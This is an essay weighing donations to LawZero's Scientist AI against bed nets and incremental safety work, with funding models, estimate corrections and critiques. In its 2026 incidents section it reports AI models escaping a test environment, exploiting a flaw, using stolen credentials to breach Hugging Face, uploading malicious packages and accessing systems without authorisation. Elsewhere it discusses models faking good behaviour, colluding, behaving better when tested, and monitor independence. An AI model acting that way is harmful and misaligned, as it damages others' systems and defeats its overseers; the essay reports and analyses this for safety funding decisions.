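This example assumes a 10% chance that the Scientist AI problem is solved at some level of total funding between US$35 million and US$5 billion. The natural logarithm of y/x, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower, is about 4.96. At US$35 million, the next million raises the chance of success by 0.1 / (35 × 4.96), or 0.058 percentage points. At US$250 million, it raises the chance by 0.008 percentage points.

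The table converts these figures into costs per expected life saved. The third column uses the base example's values for the other four inputs (timing, use, the share of risk removed and the baseline risk). The last column uses a third of each of those values.

| Money already committed | Chance added by the next US$1 million (percentage points) | Cost per expected life, base inputs | Cost per expected life, other four inputs cut to a third |
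|---|---|---|---|
| US$35 million | 0.058 | about $50 | about $3,900 |
| US$250 million | 0.008 | about $345 | about $28,000 |
| US$1 billion | 0.002 | about $1,400 | about $112,000 |

With the base inputs, another dollar for Scientist AI saves more lives than a dollar for bed nets, at $5,000 per life, until total funding reaches about US$3.6 billion. With the pessimistic inputs, the cut-off is about US$45 million. A donor who held the pessimistic view throughout could therefore have been right to give in June 2025 and to stop after the September 2026 announcement.

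Raising the upper end of the range tenfold, from US$5 billion to US$50 billion, lowers the value of the next million dollars by about a third, because the upper end appears only inside a logarithm. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt concludes that a problem's difficulty often affects the answer less than its scale or neglectedness, but he makes an exception for problems that may be impossible, such as building a perpetual-motion machine. The probability p is outside the logarithm, so lowering it from 10% to 1% divides the value of every dollar by ten. For a long shot like Scientist AI, p can matter more than the sevenfold fall in neglectedness.

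In the model, increasing funding from US$35 million to US$250 million has about a 4% chance of solving the problem. If it fails, a donor should lower their estimate of the chance that more money will solve it within the range from 10% to about 6.3%, even if the only thing learned is that US$250 million wasn't enough.

### How well the pattern fits real research

If returns to research are logarithmic, each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt compares this prediction with the history of whole fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has followed a similar path. Both fit the prediction, although drug approvals may have slowed for other reasons too.

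Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors rises with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. If progress on Scientist AI followed the square root of its funding, the next dollar would be worth about 2.7 times less at US$250 million than at US$35 million, instead of seven times less under the logarithmic model. Counting good researchers is a crude way to measure progress, but Scientist AI is new enough that a sevenfold drop may be an overestimate.

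### Minimum scale and the limits of money

The model can be badly wrong if a problem has a known minimum cost. Bengio expects a full-size predictor trained from scratch to cost billions. Suppose that no amount below US$2 billion can produce the full system, and that the 10% chance of success is confined to spending between US$2 billion and US$5 billion. Another US$1 million then adds nothing directly when spending is at US$35 million or US$250 million. At US$2 billion, it adds about 0.0055 percentage points to the chance of success, more than five times as much as in the original model at the same level of spending.

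Early money can still have value by persuading someone to pay the later billions. If a US$250 million proof of concept raised the chance of that funding by 20 percentage points, it would raise the chance of success by two points, or an average of 0.008 points per million dollars. This happens to equal the original model's figure at US$250 million, but the early dollars are no longer the most valuable, because a half-funded proof of concept may persuade nobody.

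A guardrail adapted from an existing model needs its own cost range, probably starting far lower. LawZero also plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. These models could show whether the training method makes a model more honest, though they will not be competitive products.

LawZero may also not be limited by money. Its launch budget was about US$20 million a year. At that rate, US$215 million would last more than ten years, so the new money is useful only if LawZero can expand quickly. Growing from 15 people to more than 200 and building a computing centre both take time. If the danger could arrive within a few years, some of the promised money may come too late to help, and a further donation would be spent even later. A small private grant could still be valuable if it immediately paid for something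 that the government money couldn't.

### Neglect as a sign of low promise

People may neglect an approach because they have the wrong incentives, or because they looked at it and judged it unpromising. Bengio blames incentives, mainly the competition that keeps companies from looking at other designs. He also calls safety a global public good, which means a company pays the full cost of providing it but receives only a small part of the benefit.

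How much the companies' lack of interest should lower a donor's estimate depends on how likely they would be to ignore a good design. Suppose a donor gives the design a 10% chance of success on technical grounds alone and assumes that companies always ignore a bad one. If they would also ignore a good one 80% of the time, their neglect lowers the estimate only to about 8%. If they would ignore a good one just 20% of the time, the estimate falls to about 2%. In the logarithmic model, an approach with a tenth of the funding has ten times the marginal value, so neglect is still an advantage in both cases. It would stop being an advantage if it lowered the estimate by more than a factor of ten.

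If Scientist AI is safer but no more capable, companies have little reason to pursue it, so their neglect is weak evidence against it. If it is also more capable, as Bengio expects, their neglect is harder to explain now that he has published the mathematics. If they still show no interest a year or two after publication, that will be stronger evidence against the design.

AI safety philanthropists are better judges for this purpose, since they don't need to sell a product. LawZero's backers include Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), all of which have funded AI safety for years. Yet its philanthropic funding stayed near US$35 million from August 2025 to April 2026, while it was trying to expand. Some donors may have shared the critics' doubts, which Wiblin summarises as worries that the approach is technically unsound, too expensive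 and too late. Others may have held back because they expected governments to pay.

### Whether the money would have come anyway

A donation can attract other money or replace it. Cotton-Barratt's calculations assume that it does neither. But he notes that early work can show other funders that an area is worthwhile, and that later funders may give less once the best opportunities have been funded.

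The first US$35 million probably attracted some of the later funding. It paid for the team that developed the theory, and LawZero calls it "catalytic". If it raised the chance of getting the US$215 million from Canada and Germany by 20 percentage points, it brought in an expected US$43 million, more than the donors gave. But Bengio was already among the world's best-known AI researchers and had founded Mila, the Québec AI institute that first housed LawZero. The Canadian government might well have backed him without the donors, so they don't deserve credit for its whole grant.

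A new donor faces the opposite problem, which is that other funders may give less in response. If someone gives US$10 million and LawZero's other funders then give US$6 million less, Scientist AI gains only US$4 million. The donor has in effect paid US$6 million towards whatever the others buy instead. The governments have promised "up to" C$300 million, so they could reduce their contributions in response to a new gift, although there is no public sign of this.

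Even if nobody else changes their plans, an extra grant may only bring forward work that would have happened later. In Cotton-Barratt's model, if a programme is spending US$100 million a year when it succeeds, an extra million now brings success forward by a hundredth of a year, or less than four days. That helps if the danger would have arrived during those days. If dangers arrive once every three years on average, the chance of this is about 0.3%.

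### Why Canada and Germany paid

The governments do not appear to have weighed the probability of success against the size of the catastrophe, so their money is not strong evidence for the expected-value argument. The ministers' statements in LawZero's press release stressed sovereignty and jobs. Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) similarly named LawZero's work as a possible joint project within an alliance meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Canada signed its letter of intent in February 2026, the month of that announcement and about four months before Bengio and colleagues published their safety theorem.

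At the conference where the ministers announced the money, someone asked Solomon whether AI poses an existential risk. He replied, "We take all the risks seriously." Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said there that his country's alliance with Canada was "very much" about avoiding dependence on the United States and China, CityNews reported. After the two ministers met in November, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026) mentioned the investments in LawZero and Cohere together, under the heading of AI sovereignty.

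Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was on the conference panel with both ministers. He rejects numerical estimates of extinction risk as a "gut vibe check". A government that funds both Gomez and Bengio has probably not adopted either man's view of the danger. Canada's investment in Cohere also came with a promise of at least 1,000 technical jobs.

Safety did play some part. Wildberger described Scientist AI as an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents", and officials may have studied the design more closely than the speeches suggest. Politicians also tend to give the reasons most likely to please voters. Still, the grant should raise a donor's own estimate of the odds very little.

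These motives lower the opportunity cost of the public money. Without LawZero, Ottawa would more plausibly have spent its share on computing centres or another Canadian company than on bed nets or on making existing agents safer. But the same motives may also make the research more expensive, because LawZero will build its computing infrastructure in Canada, whether or not that is cheapest. If a fifth of the C$300 million goes to the added expense of building in Canada instead of to research, LawZero's effective total is about US$207 million, and another million from a private donor is worth about 20% more than the table shows.

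## The alternative of funding work on agents already in use

A donor with another million dollars for AI safety could spend it on making the agents companies already run safer instead of on Scientist AI. In his interview with Bengio for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said that most people entering technical AI safety choose this incremental work. They reason that fixing the worst faults might cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%. Wiblin still called 10% a preposterous risk to run, but cutting it to zero would be worth only a quarter as much as the first reduction.

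Bengio's reply about the logarithmic scale fails for a one-off risk, but it is stronger if the risk returns with each new generation of AI. Suppose companies release ten generations, all equally risky. Humanity's chance of surviving all ten is 0.1% if each carries a 50% risk, 35% if each carries a 10% risk, and 100% if the risk is zero. Cutting the risk per generation from 50% to 10% therefore raises the chance of survival by about 35 percentage points, and cutting it from 10% to zero adds another 65. Wiblin seems to have meant the total risk, so his ratio is still correct, but a donor who expects the risk to recur should value a very safe design more than his figures suggest.

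Bengio also said that the two kinds of work are "not mutually exclusive". Both can be funded, but each dollar can go to only one of them. The comparison also changes if the fixes might fail. Suppose they have a 60% chance of cutting the risk from 50% to 10% and otherwise leave it unchanged. They would then reduce the risk by an expected 0.6 × 40 = 24 percentage points. A new design certain to remove the remaining risk would reduce it by an expected 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 points, slightly more than the fixes. If the design has only a 5% chance of working, its expected reduction is 1.3 points.

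His last reply was that Scientist AI would cost a fraction of what companies spend. That means the world can afford to fund both Scientist AI and work on agents already in use, and that cancelling the programme would free little money for anything else. But the low cost doesn't make Scientist AI the best use of that money.

### What the next US$100 million would buy

The 24 points and the 1.3 points are totals, and no donation would account for all of either. Companies have already made many of the obvious fixes and will pay for more, since customers don't want agents that damage their systems. A donor needs to know how much of the remaining risk extra money would remove.

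Raising total funding for Scientist AI from US$250 million to US$350 million would add about 0.68 percentage points to the chance that the design works, according to a rough estimate from the logarithmic model of research funding. With the base example's figures for timing (30%), use (30%) and the share of risk removed (50%), the extra US$100 million would remove about 0.03% of the baseline risk in expectation, or one part in 3,300.

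The fixes in Wiblin's example remove four-fifths of the risk. If they cost US$10 billion altogether, which is a guess, each US$100 million removes 0.8% of the risk on average, about 26 times as much as the same money spent on Scientist AI. Returns diminish, so the next US$100 million would remove less than the average, but it would have to remove less than about a twenty-sixth of the average for Scientist AI to be the better buy.

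It could fall that far if the donor paid for work the companies would have done anyway. If they would have funded 97% of it themselves, the donor's US$100 million removes only 0.024% of the risk, and Scientist AI is the slightly better choice. The best incremental projects for a donor are therefore those that companies have little reason to fund, such as outside testing that might delay a release.

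Some of those projects probably exist. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to work on independent testing at METR. He argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety.

Bengio doubts the value of the companies' own safety work for another reason. In an open letter to their employees, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he writes that this work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. A fix that removes one danger but lets a company release a stronger model sooner may reduce total risk by less than it seems to, or even increase it. This objection is much weaker against testing by outsiders.

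### Whether the two would fail together

The value of a long shot also depends on whether it would work in cases where incremental work fails. Suppose incremental work has a 60% chance of preventing a catastrophe and the long shot has a 5% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 62%. If the long shot works only in cases where incremental work does too, the chance stays at 60%. If it works only in cases where incremental work fails, the chance is 65%.

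The long shot's contribution is the 40% chance that incremental work fails, multiplied by the long shot's chance of working in that case. That second chance is 5% if the two are independent, but it could be anywhere from zero to 12.5%. A donor who knows only that the long shot has a 5% chance of working overall therefore can't tell whether it would add anything.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai tried to judge which safety methods would fail together. In their example, ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the safeguards always fail together, the chance of disaster is still 10%.

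They compared seven methods under seven conditions that could make a method fail. The table shows their verdicts on four of the methods. In training on AI feedback, one AI system scores another's answers against written principles. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty and adjusts it.

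| Condition | Training on AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much cost or lost performance | Holds up | Unclear | Holds up | May fail |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | Holds up | Unclear |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | May fail | Holds up | May fail | Holds up |
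| AI systems collude | May fail | May fail | Holds up | Unclear |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model harmful in general | May fail | May fail | Holds up | Holds up |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | May fail | May fail | Holds up | Holds up |
| Safety training carries over badly to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds up |

AI feedback is cheap and fits current training methods, but it may fail in six of the seven conditions. Scientist AI does not fail in four of those six, which supports Bengio's case for diversification, and the results for the other two are unclear. Its one definite weakness is lower capability. Dung and Mai expect it to lag far behind ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so private companies probably won't use it. They suggest that a publicly funded programme would be better placed to develop it.

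However, a donor can get variety more cheaply. Debate and representation engineering together cover every condition except the last, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them with current training. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, so this combination is also partly a long shot.

These verdicts are exploratory judgements, not experimental results, and describe the 2025 proposal for a goal-free system trained from scratch. Dung and Mai reason that such a system can't fake good behaviour because faking requires agency. That reason no longer applies once LawZero turns the predictor into an agent. A guardrail adapted from an existing model would also start with what that model had learned, so its failures would probably overlap more with those of the agents it checks.

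One reason to expect less overlap is that companies are most likely to want a different design after their own methods have visibly failed. Scientist AI could then be more likely to be used when it is needed. That requires a failure serious enough to get the companies' attention but not catastrophic.

### Incidents with agents in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 might qualify as such warnings. The most serious was the July breach of Hugging Face by two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system (Fortune, 2026). The models broke out of an isolated test environment, found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them internet access, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's live systems.

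Other cases came to light in September. Rai (2026) reports in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that researchers revealed a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. The agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages and tried to obtain users' credentials. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which one of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a security test. The company then expanded its search for similar cases to about 481 million transcripts.

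The reported harm to computer systems and the people who depend on them was real, though far less severe than extinction, and it happened at companies with large safety teams. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, though both were also said to be working on more powerful models. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

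These events strengthen the case for incremental work. Better isolation of test environments could prevent some of the same harm next month, while Scientist AI could not. Researchers can also count incidents before and after a fix, so they learn sooner whether the funding is helping. But fewer small incidents wouldn't prove that the risk of a catastrophe had fallen, especially if models behave better when they detect a test.

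The incidents also give Bengio's diagnosis some support. In OpenAI's assessment, its models had used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks, which fits his account of reinforcement learning better than his account of imitation. If reinforcement learning reliably produces such strategies, developers may have to fix the problem again in each new model.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) reject the idea that the Hugging Face breach shows an AI with a will of its own. They argue that a language model extends a story its context has already begun and can't reassess whether the plan still makes sense, so they see the breach as showing the limits of the models' intelligence. The disagreement matters more for Scientist AI as a whole than for its guardrail. If agents cause harm by following a task too literally, removing hidden goals from their training may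 not help much, but an outside check on harmful actions would help whatever the cause.

### Who has called it a diversion

No named critic appears to have publicly called LawZero a diversion from work on existing agents. Wiblin came closest, but he was predicting that the companies would say, "This is a distraction". *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* says the full plan can't work but still welcomes Bengio's work on safety. Researchers who choose incremental work may well consider Scientist AI a poor investment without believing that it takes anything from them.

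People who put present harms first make a broader complaint. The technology news site The Decoder, in its coverage of LawZero's launch, mentioned unnamed critics who say that the kind of donors behind it overlook problems such as bias and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender accuses AI companies of using talk of powerful AI to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. She is criticizing the companies' marketing, and LawZero has no such product to market.

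In Obsolete's 2023 interview, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Bengio called the choice between present and future harms a false one. He pointed out that the regulation he wants would also cover disinformation, cyberattacks and human rights violations. This is a good argument about laws, since one law can deal with several harms, but a weaker one about research budgets, because a dollar spent on the mathematics of predictors doesn't compensate a worker or reduce a data centre's water use.

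A critic who puts present harms first also has to reject the cost-effectiveness estimates. With funding at US$250 million, the pessimistic estimate was that the next million dollars would save one expected life for about every $28,000 spent. If a government values a life at $7 million, each dollar brings $250 of expected benefit, which few projects against present harms could match. The critic could reasonably reply that this estimate relies on guessed odds, while workers are already being harmed.

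Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, instead want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected part. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making one company's model safe would still leave people exposed to other models. This challenges incremental safety work as much as Scientist AI. Their approach also addresses careless developers who refuse to use a safe design and people who use an obedient AI to attack others.

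In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. If they are right, Scientist AI has little value even if it works, because the breakthrough it offers isn't needed. If they are wrong, resilience may not be enough, because a system far more capable than people could overcome defences built for ordinary attacks. Resilience is a better use of money against limited disasters, but its advantage shrinks as the feared AI becomes more powerful.

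A complaint from Canada's technology industry sounds similar but is about the country's adoption of AI. In *They say Canada's AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*, a column for The Logic, Patriquin (2025) quotes business figures who think warnings from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, have slowed the country's use of AI. Nicole Janssen, who runs an AI consultancy and sits with Bengio on a government advisory council, says scaremongering has left Canadians less knowledgeable about AI and less willing to adopt it. Benjamin Bergen, then the outgoing president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, says people without optimism shouldn't work in technology.

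Bengio's critics in business complain that his speeches discourage customers, not that LawZero takes money from better research. Patriquin notes that Canada ranks near the bottom of a 2025 KPMG survey on AI training and literacy, but concedes that this may be a coincidence. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, comes closer to an argument about diversion when she says Bengio and Hinton can take up only "so much oxygen", but she means public attention. Bengio answered that scientists have a duty to warn people and that safety makes AI reliable enough for lasting growth. If he is right about reliability, a working guardrail would help the businesses that complain about him.

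### Whether money, researchers and computing power really move

LawZero's public money has probably taken little from incremental work, since the governments' main aims were sovereignty and jobs. Canada also funds other alignment research. In July 2025 it announced a joint project with the United Kingdom that offers researchers grants of up to $1.8 million and access to computing power (Government of Canada, 2025). Bengio is on the project's advisory board. Canada's reported C$150 million for LawZero is more than 80 times that grant limit, but the joint project came first, and there is no sign that Ottawa cut it to pay for LawZero.

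Philanthropic money is more likely to be available for work on agents already in use. Several of LawZero's donors fund AI safety in general, so they could have given the same money to a team testing current models. The Gates Foundation, by contrast, will use AI to help reduce poverty and improve health, its chief executive has said, according to The Logic. Its grant to LawZero may therefore have come at the expense of work that saves lives more directly.

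Researchers are harder to replace than money. Bengio's October letter says that LawZero and similar groups lack time "and people like you". He accepts that employees have real reasons to stay at a company, including better access to information and resources. But he is addressing employees who put safety first, so he is likely to attract people from the companies' safety teams, which would leave fewer people to do incremental work.

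The size of that loss depends on who replaces the researchers who leave. If a company loses a safety researcher and hires someone 90% as productive, incremental work loses only a tenth of a researcher's output, while LawZero gains a full researcher. If the company doesn't replace the researcher, incremental work loses as much as LawZero gains. The best recruit for safety is a researcher who had been making models more powerful, because their departure also slows that work.

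Departures can also put pressure on the companies. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the companies fear losing staff who come to see them as the bad guys. He wants more people to hold them to account, as objecting employees, investigative journalists or independent experts, and he thinks this work has achieved a lot for modest effort. One of his examples is a draft federal law that Anthropic had quietly circulated, under which an order to stop training a dangerous model would expire after 45 days. Accountability work is a third option for a donor, and it may suit a small grant better than research that needs large models.

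Computing power seems the least contested of the three. LawZero plans to set up dedicated computing infrastructure with two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It would pay for this with new money, so no existing safety team would have to give up its machines. If an AI company adopted Scientist AI, however, its safety team would have to divide its computing budget between the new design and the old methods.

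### A guardrail is work on existing agents

A donor who gives to LawZero today is partly funding the alternative, because LawZero's guardrail would check agents that companies already run. If LawZero builds the guardrail by adapting an existing model, it would count as incremental safety work.

A guardrail could be valuable without being the best monitor available, as long as it makes different mistakes. Wiblin told Bengio that Anthropic seemed to have settled on using its Mythos model to monitor itself, because other models did the job less well. He thought a less intelligent monitor built differently would at least be independent. If the usual monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, a second copy that misses the same ones adds nothing. An independent monitor that misses 30% is much worse on its own, but combined with the usual monitor it would miss only 3%.

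It is less clear that a guardrail would have stopped the incidents of 2026. Several took place during security tests in which the models were supposed to break into something, so the guardrail would have had to recognise that a target was a real system and not part of the exercise. It could also miss harm that builds up over many steps that each look acceptable. LawZero could test for both problems using records of past incidents, and those tests would be useful to the companies even if the larger design never worked.

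Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero, told The Logic that if other companies' models become so safe that nobody buys LawZero's product, "We've won." The same article cites a forecast by Precedence Research that the market for products that manage AI trust, risk and security will grow nearly sixfold, to US$21 billion a year by 2035. Such forecasts are unreliable, but if private investors do put billions into guardrails, a donor's money will add little there. It would then do more good funding the parts of LawZero's programme that no customer will pay for yet, which are also the most likely to fail.

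## Why estimates for long shots tend to be too high

In the base example, saving a life through Scientist AI costs about $280, which makes it about 18 times as good as bed nets at $5,000 per life. The $280 figure comes from multiplying guesses. Estimates for long shots are more often too high than too low, partly because donors look closely only at projects that already seem good, so a donor can't count on the errors to roughly cancel out.

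### The luckiest estimate wins

Suppose a donor compares three equally valuable projects. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its random error averages zero, and the errors have a standard deviation of one unit. The donor picks the project with the highest estimate, which is the one with the highest error. The highest of three such errors averages 0.85 units, so the chosen project is worth, on average, 0.85 units less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

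The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that the average disappointment falls to 0.54 units if the three true values are one unit apart, and to 0.21 if they are two units apart. Their original paper gave these figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error. With true values one unit apart, the donor still picks the best project 73% of the time, even though the estimate for the chosen project is too high on average.

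Errors in estimates for long shots are better measured in powers of ten. If these errors have a standard deviation of one power of ten, the best-looking of three equally good projects typically appears seven times as good as it is, and the best-looking of ten appears about 35 times as good. This affects even a donor who has only considered Scientist AI, because researchers propose the ideas that look best to them, and interviewers and funders then choose among the proposals.

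### Correcting a rough estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that even a single estimate needs correcting if it is rough. He compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled this by adding ten imaginary average reviews of 3.66 stars each to every beer. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

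The same idea works for grants. The donor starts with a prior, which describes how good similar projects usually are, and moves from it towards the new estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the smaller the move. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote up the formula for GiveWell:

Corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × centre of the prior

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here the prior and the estimate's error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and σ respectively. When values range over several powers of ten, the donor applies the formula to their logarithms.

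Suppose a funder estimates that a grant is 100 times as good as a benchmark such as bed nets. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the estimate is 2 and the benchmark is 0. The prior is centred on the benchmark with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1. The weight w on the estimate is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, so the corrected logarithm is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The grant's corrected median is 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times the benchmark, with about a 19% chance that the grant is worse than the benchmark.

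The mean is about 4.3 times the benchmark. It is higher than the median because the grant could turn out far better than expected. A donor who wants to maximise expected value should use the mean. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Weight on the estimate | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 20% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Prior has a standard deviation of one power of ten | 50% | 10 | 38 |
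| Prior has a standard deviation of a quarter of a power of ten | 6% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Error is half a power of ten | 50% | 10 | 14 |
| Error is two powers of ten | 6% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Prior is centred on a tenth of the benchmark | 20% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prior is centred on ten times the benchmark | 20% | 16 | 27 |
| Estimate is 1,000 times the benchmark | 20% | 4.0 | 6.8 |

Better evidence can raise a project's corrected median more than a higher estimate can. Halving the error quadruples the corrected median, while making the estimate ten times as large raises it by only about 60%.

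Under the first row's assumptions, Scientist AI's advantage over bed nets falls from 18 times to a median of 1.8 and a mean of 3.0. That row assumes an error of one power of ten, which is about right if each of the base example's five probabilities could be off by a factor of three and the errors are independent. If the same optimism affects all five, the error is about 2.4 powers of ten and the corrected median falls to 1.1.

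The correction can also change which project looks best. Suppose a test for existing agents appears five times as good as bed nets, and its estimate has an error of only a factor of two. With the same prior, its corrected median is 3.3 and its mean is 3.9, both higher than the figures for Scientist AI.

The hardest part is choosing the prior. GiveWell's post asks whether a deworming charity should be compared with the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and notes that nobody has these averages. The choice is harder still for Scientist AI. Bed nets are among the best-tested ways to save lives, so a prior centred on them is generous to an untested project. But someone who thinks preventing extinction is an unusually good cause could reasonably centre the prior higher, and in the table this judgement alone can change the answer by a factor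 of 40.

A donor should also avoid correcting for the same doubt twice. If the 10% chance that the design works already reflects how often ambitious research fails, a second discount for the same risk would make the estimate too low.

Karnofsky applied a harsher version of the adjustment to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless the victim hands over a few dollars. He used ordinary values instead of logarithms and assumed that the error is as large as the claim. With a prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a claimed value of X then shrinks to X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so more extravagant claims count for less. In the logarithmic version, larger claims count for more unless their errors grow too. Which version is right depends on how common extremely good projects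 are, and a donor can't learn that from the estimate.

Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula. One of those intuitions was that if donors fund whichever charity has the highest estimate, charities have no reason to publish details that might lower theirs.

### Forgotten steps and hopeful estimators

The formula assumes that an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But every condition in a chain has a probability of at most 100%, so leaving one out can only make the product too high. The 10% chance that Scientist AI works is based on four conditions, which don't include LawZero recruiting enough engineers, the training data staying free of tampering, or the designers choosing a definition of harm that covers the real dangers. If each of these has an 80% chance of holding, the 10% falls to about 5%.

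The people who make an estimate may also want it to be high. Bengio says that people's wish to feel good about their work biases them, and he includes himself. He told 80,000 Hours that he had heard the arguments about loss of control for more than a decade and had read Stuart Russell's book on the subject in 2019. He paid the arguments little attention because he was working to make AI smarter and wanted to believe that this was good. He said money was not the reason. Concern for his children changed his mind after ChatGPT came out.

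Bengio now has a different project to feel good about, and he used the same interview to ask for researchers and donations. That doesn't show he is wrong about Scientist AI. Wiblin warned him that the other side can make a similar accusation, that people who worry about AI have read too much science fiction. He added that neither accusation persuades anyone. A donor can still allow for the bias by getting estimates from people who would gain nothing from the grant. If each of the five probabilities in the base example is only 1.5 times too high, the estimated benefit is about 7.6 times too high.

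### Whether anyone can estimate the risk of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a more basic objection about the baseline risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments should not rely on any of the published figures. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and none of these is good enough for extinction from AI.

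Insurers can estimate the odds of a car accident from past cases because many similar drivers have had accidents. Statisticians call such a group of cases a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect and that forecasters do reasonably well even with some unusual political events, but they think extinction from AI is far more unusual. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

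A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but scientists can use the frequency of thousands of small impacts to estimate the danger. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI has no equivalent theory, because the danger depends on inventions and political decisions that nobody knows how to model.

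That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters tried to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The general forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

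They argue that a forecaster's record on other questions is not much help either. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, using a common scoring method. A test that concentrates on rare events would need far fewer. If a forecaster correctly gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. Such a test could expose a general habit of exaggerating small risks, but it would not show that skill at predicting other rare events carries over to AI.

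Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect exaggerated estimates of the extinction risk from AI. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also encourage high estimates, because they impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. Under these rules, an unsure forecaster does better by choosing a number near the top of the plausible range. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

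The essay's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. It does not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, and it says that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, which would include a philanthropist considering LawZero. Its main target is restrictions on AI development, which a government must justify to the people they burden. Canada and Germany are spending public money on LawZero but aren't banning anything, and they have reasons to fund it that hold even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

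The objection matters most when a donor is choosing between Scientist AI and bed nets, because the baseline risk doesn't cancel out of that comparison. Lowering the estimated risk from 1% to 0.01% makes each life Scientist AI is expected to save a hundred times as expensive.

### Replies, and what Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that this is itself a claim about how probable extinction is. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high.

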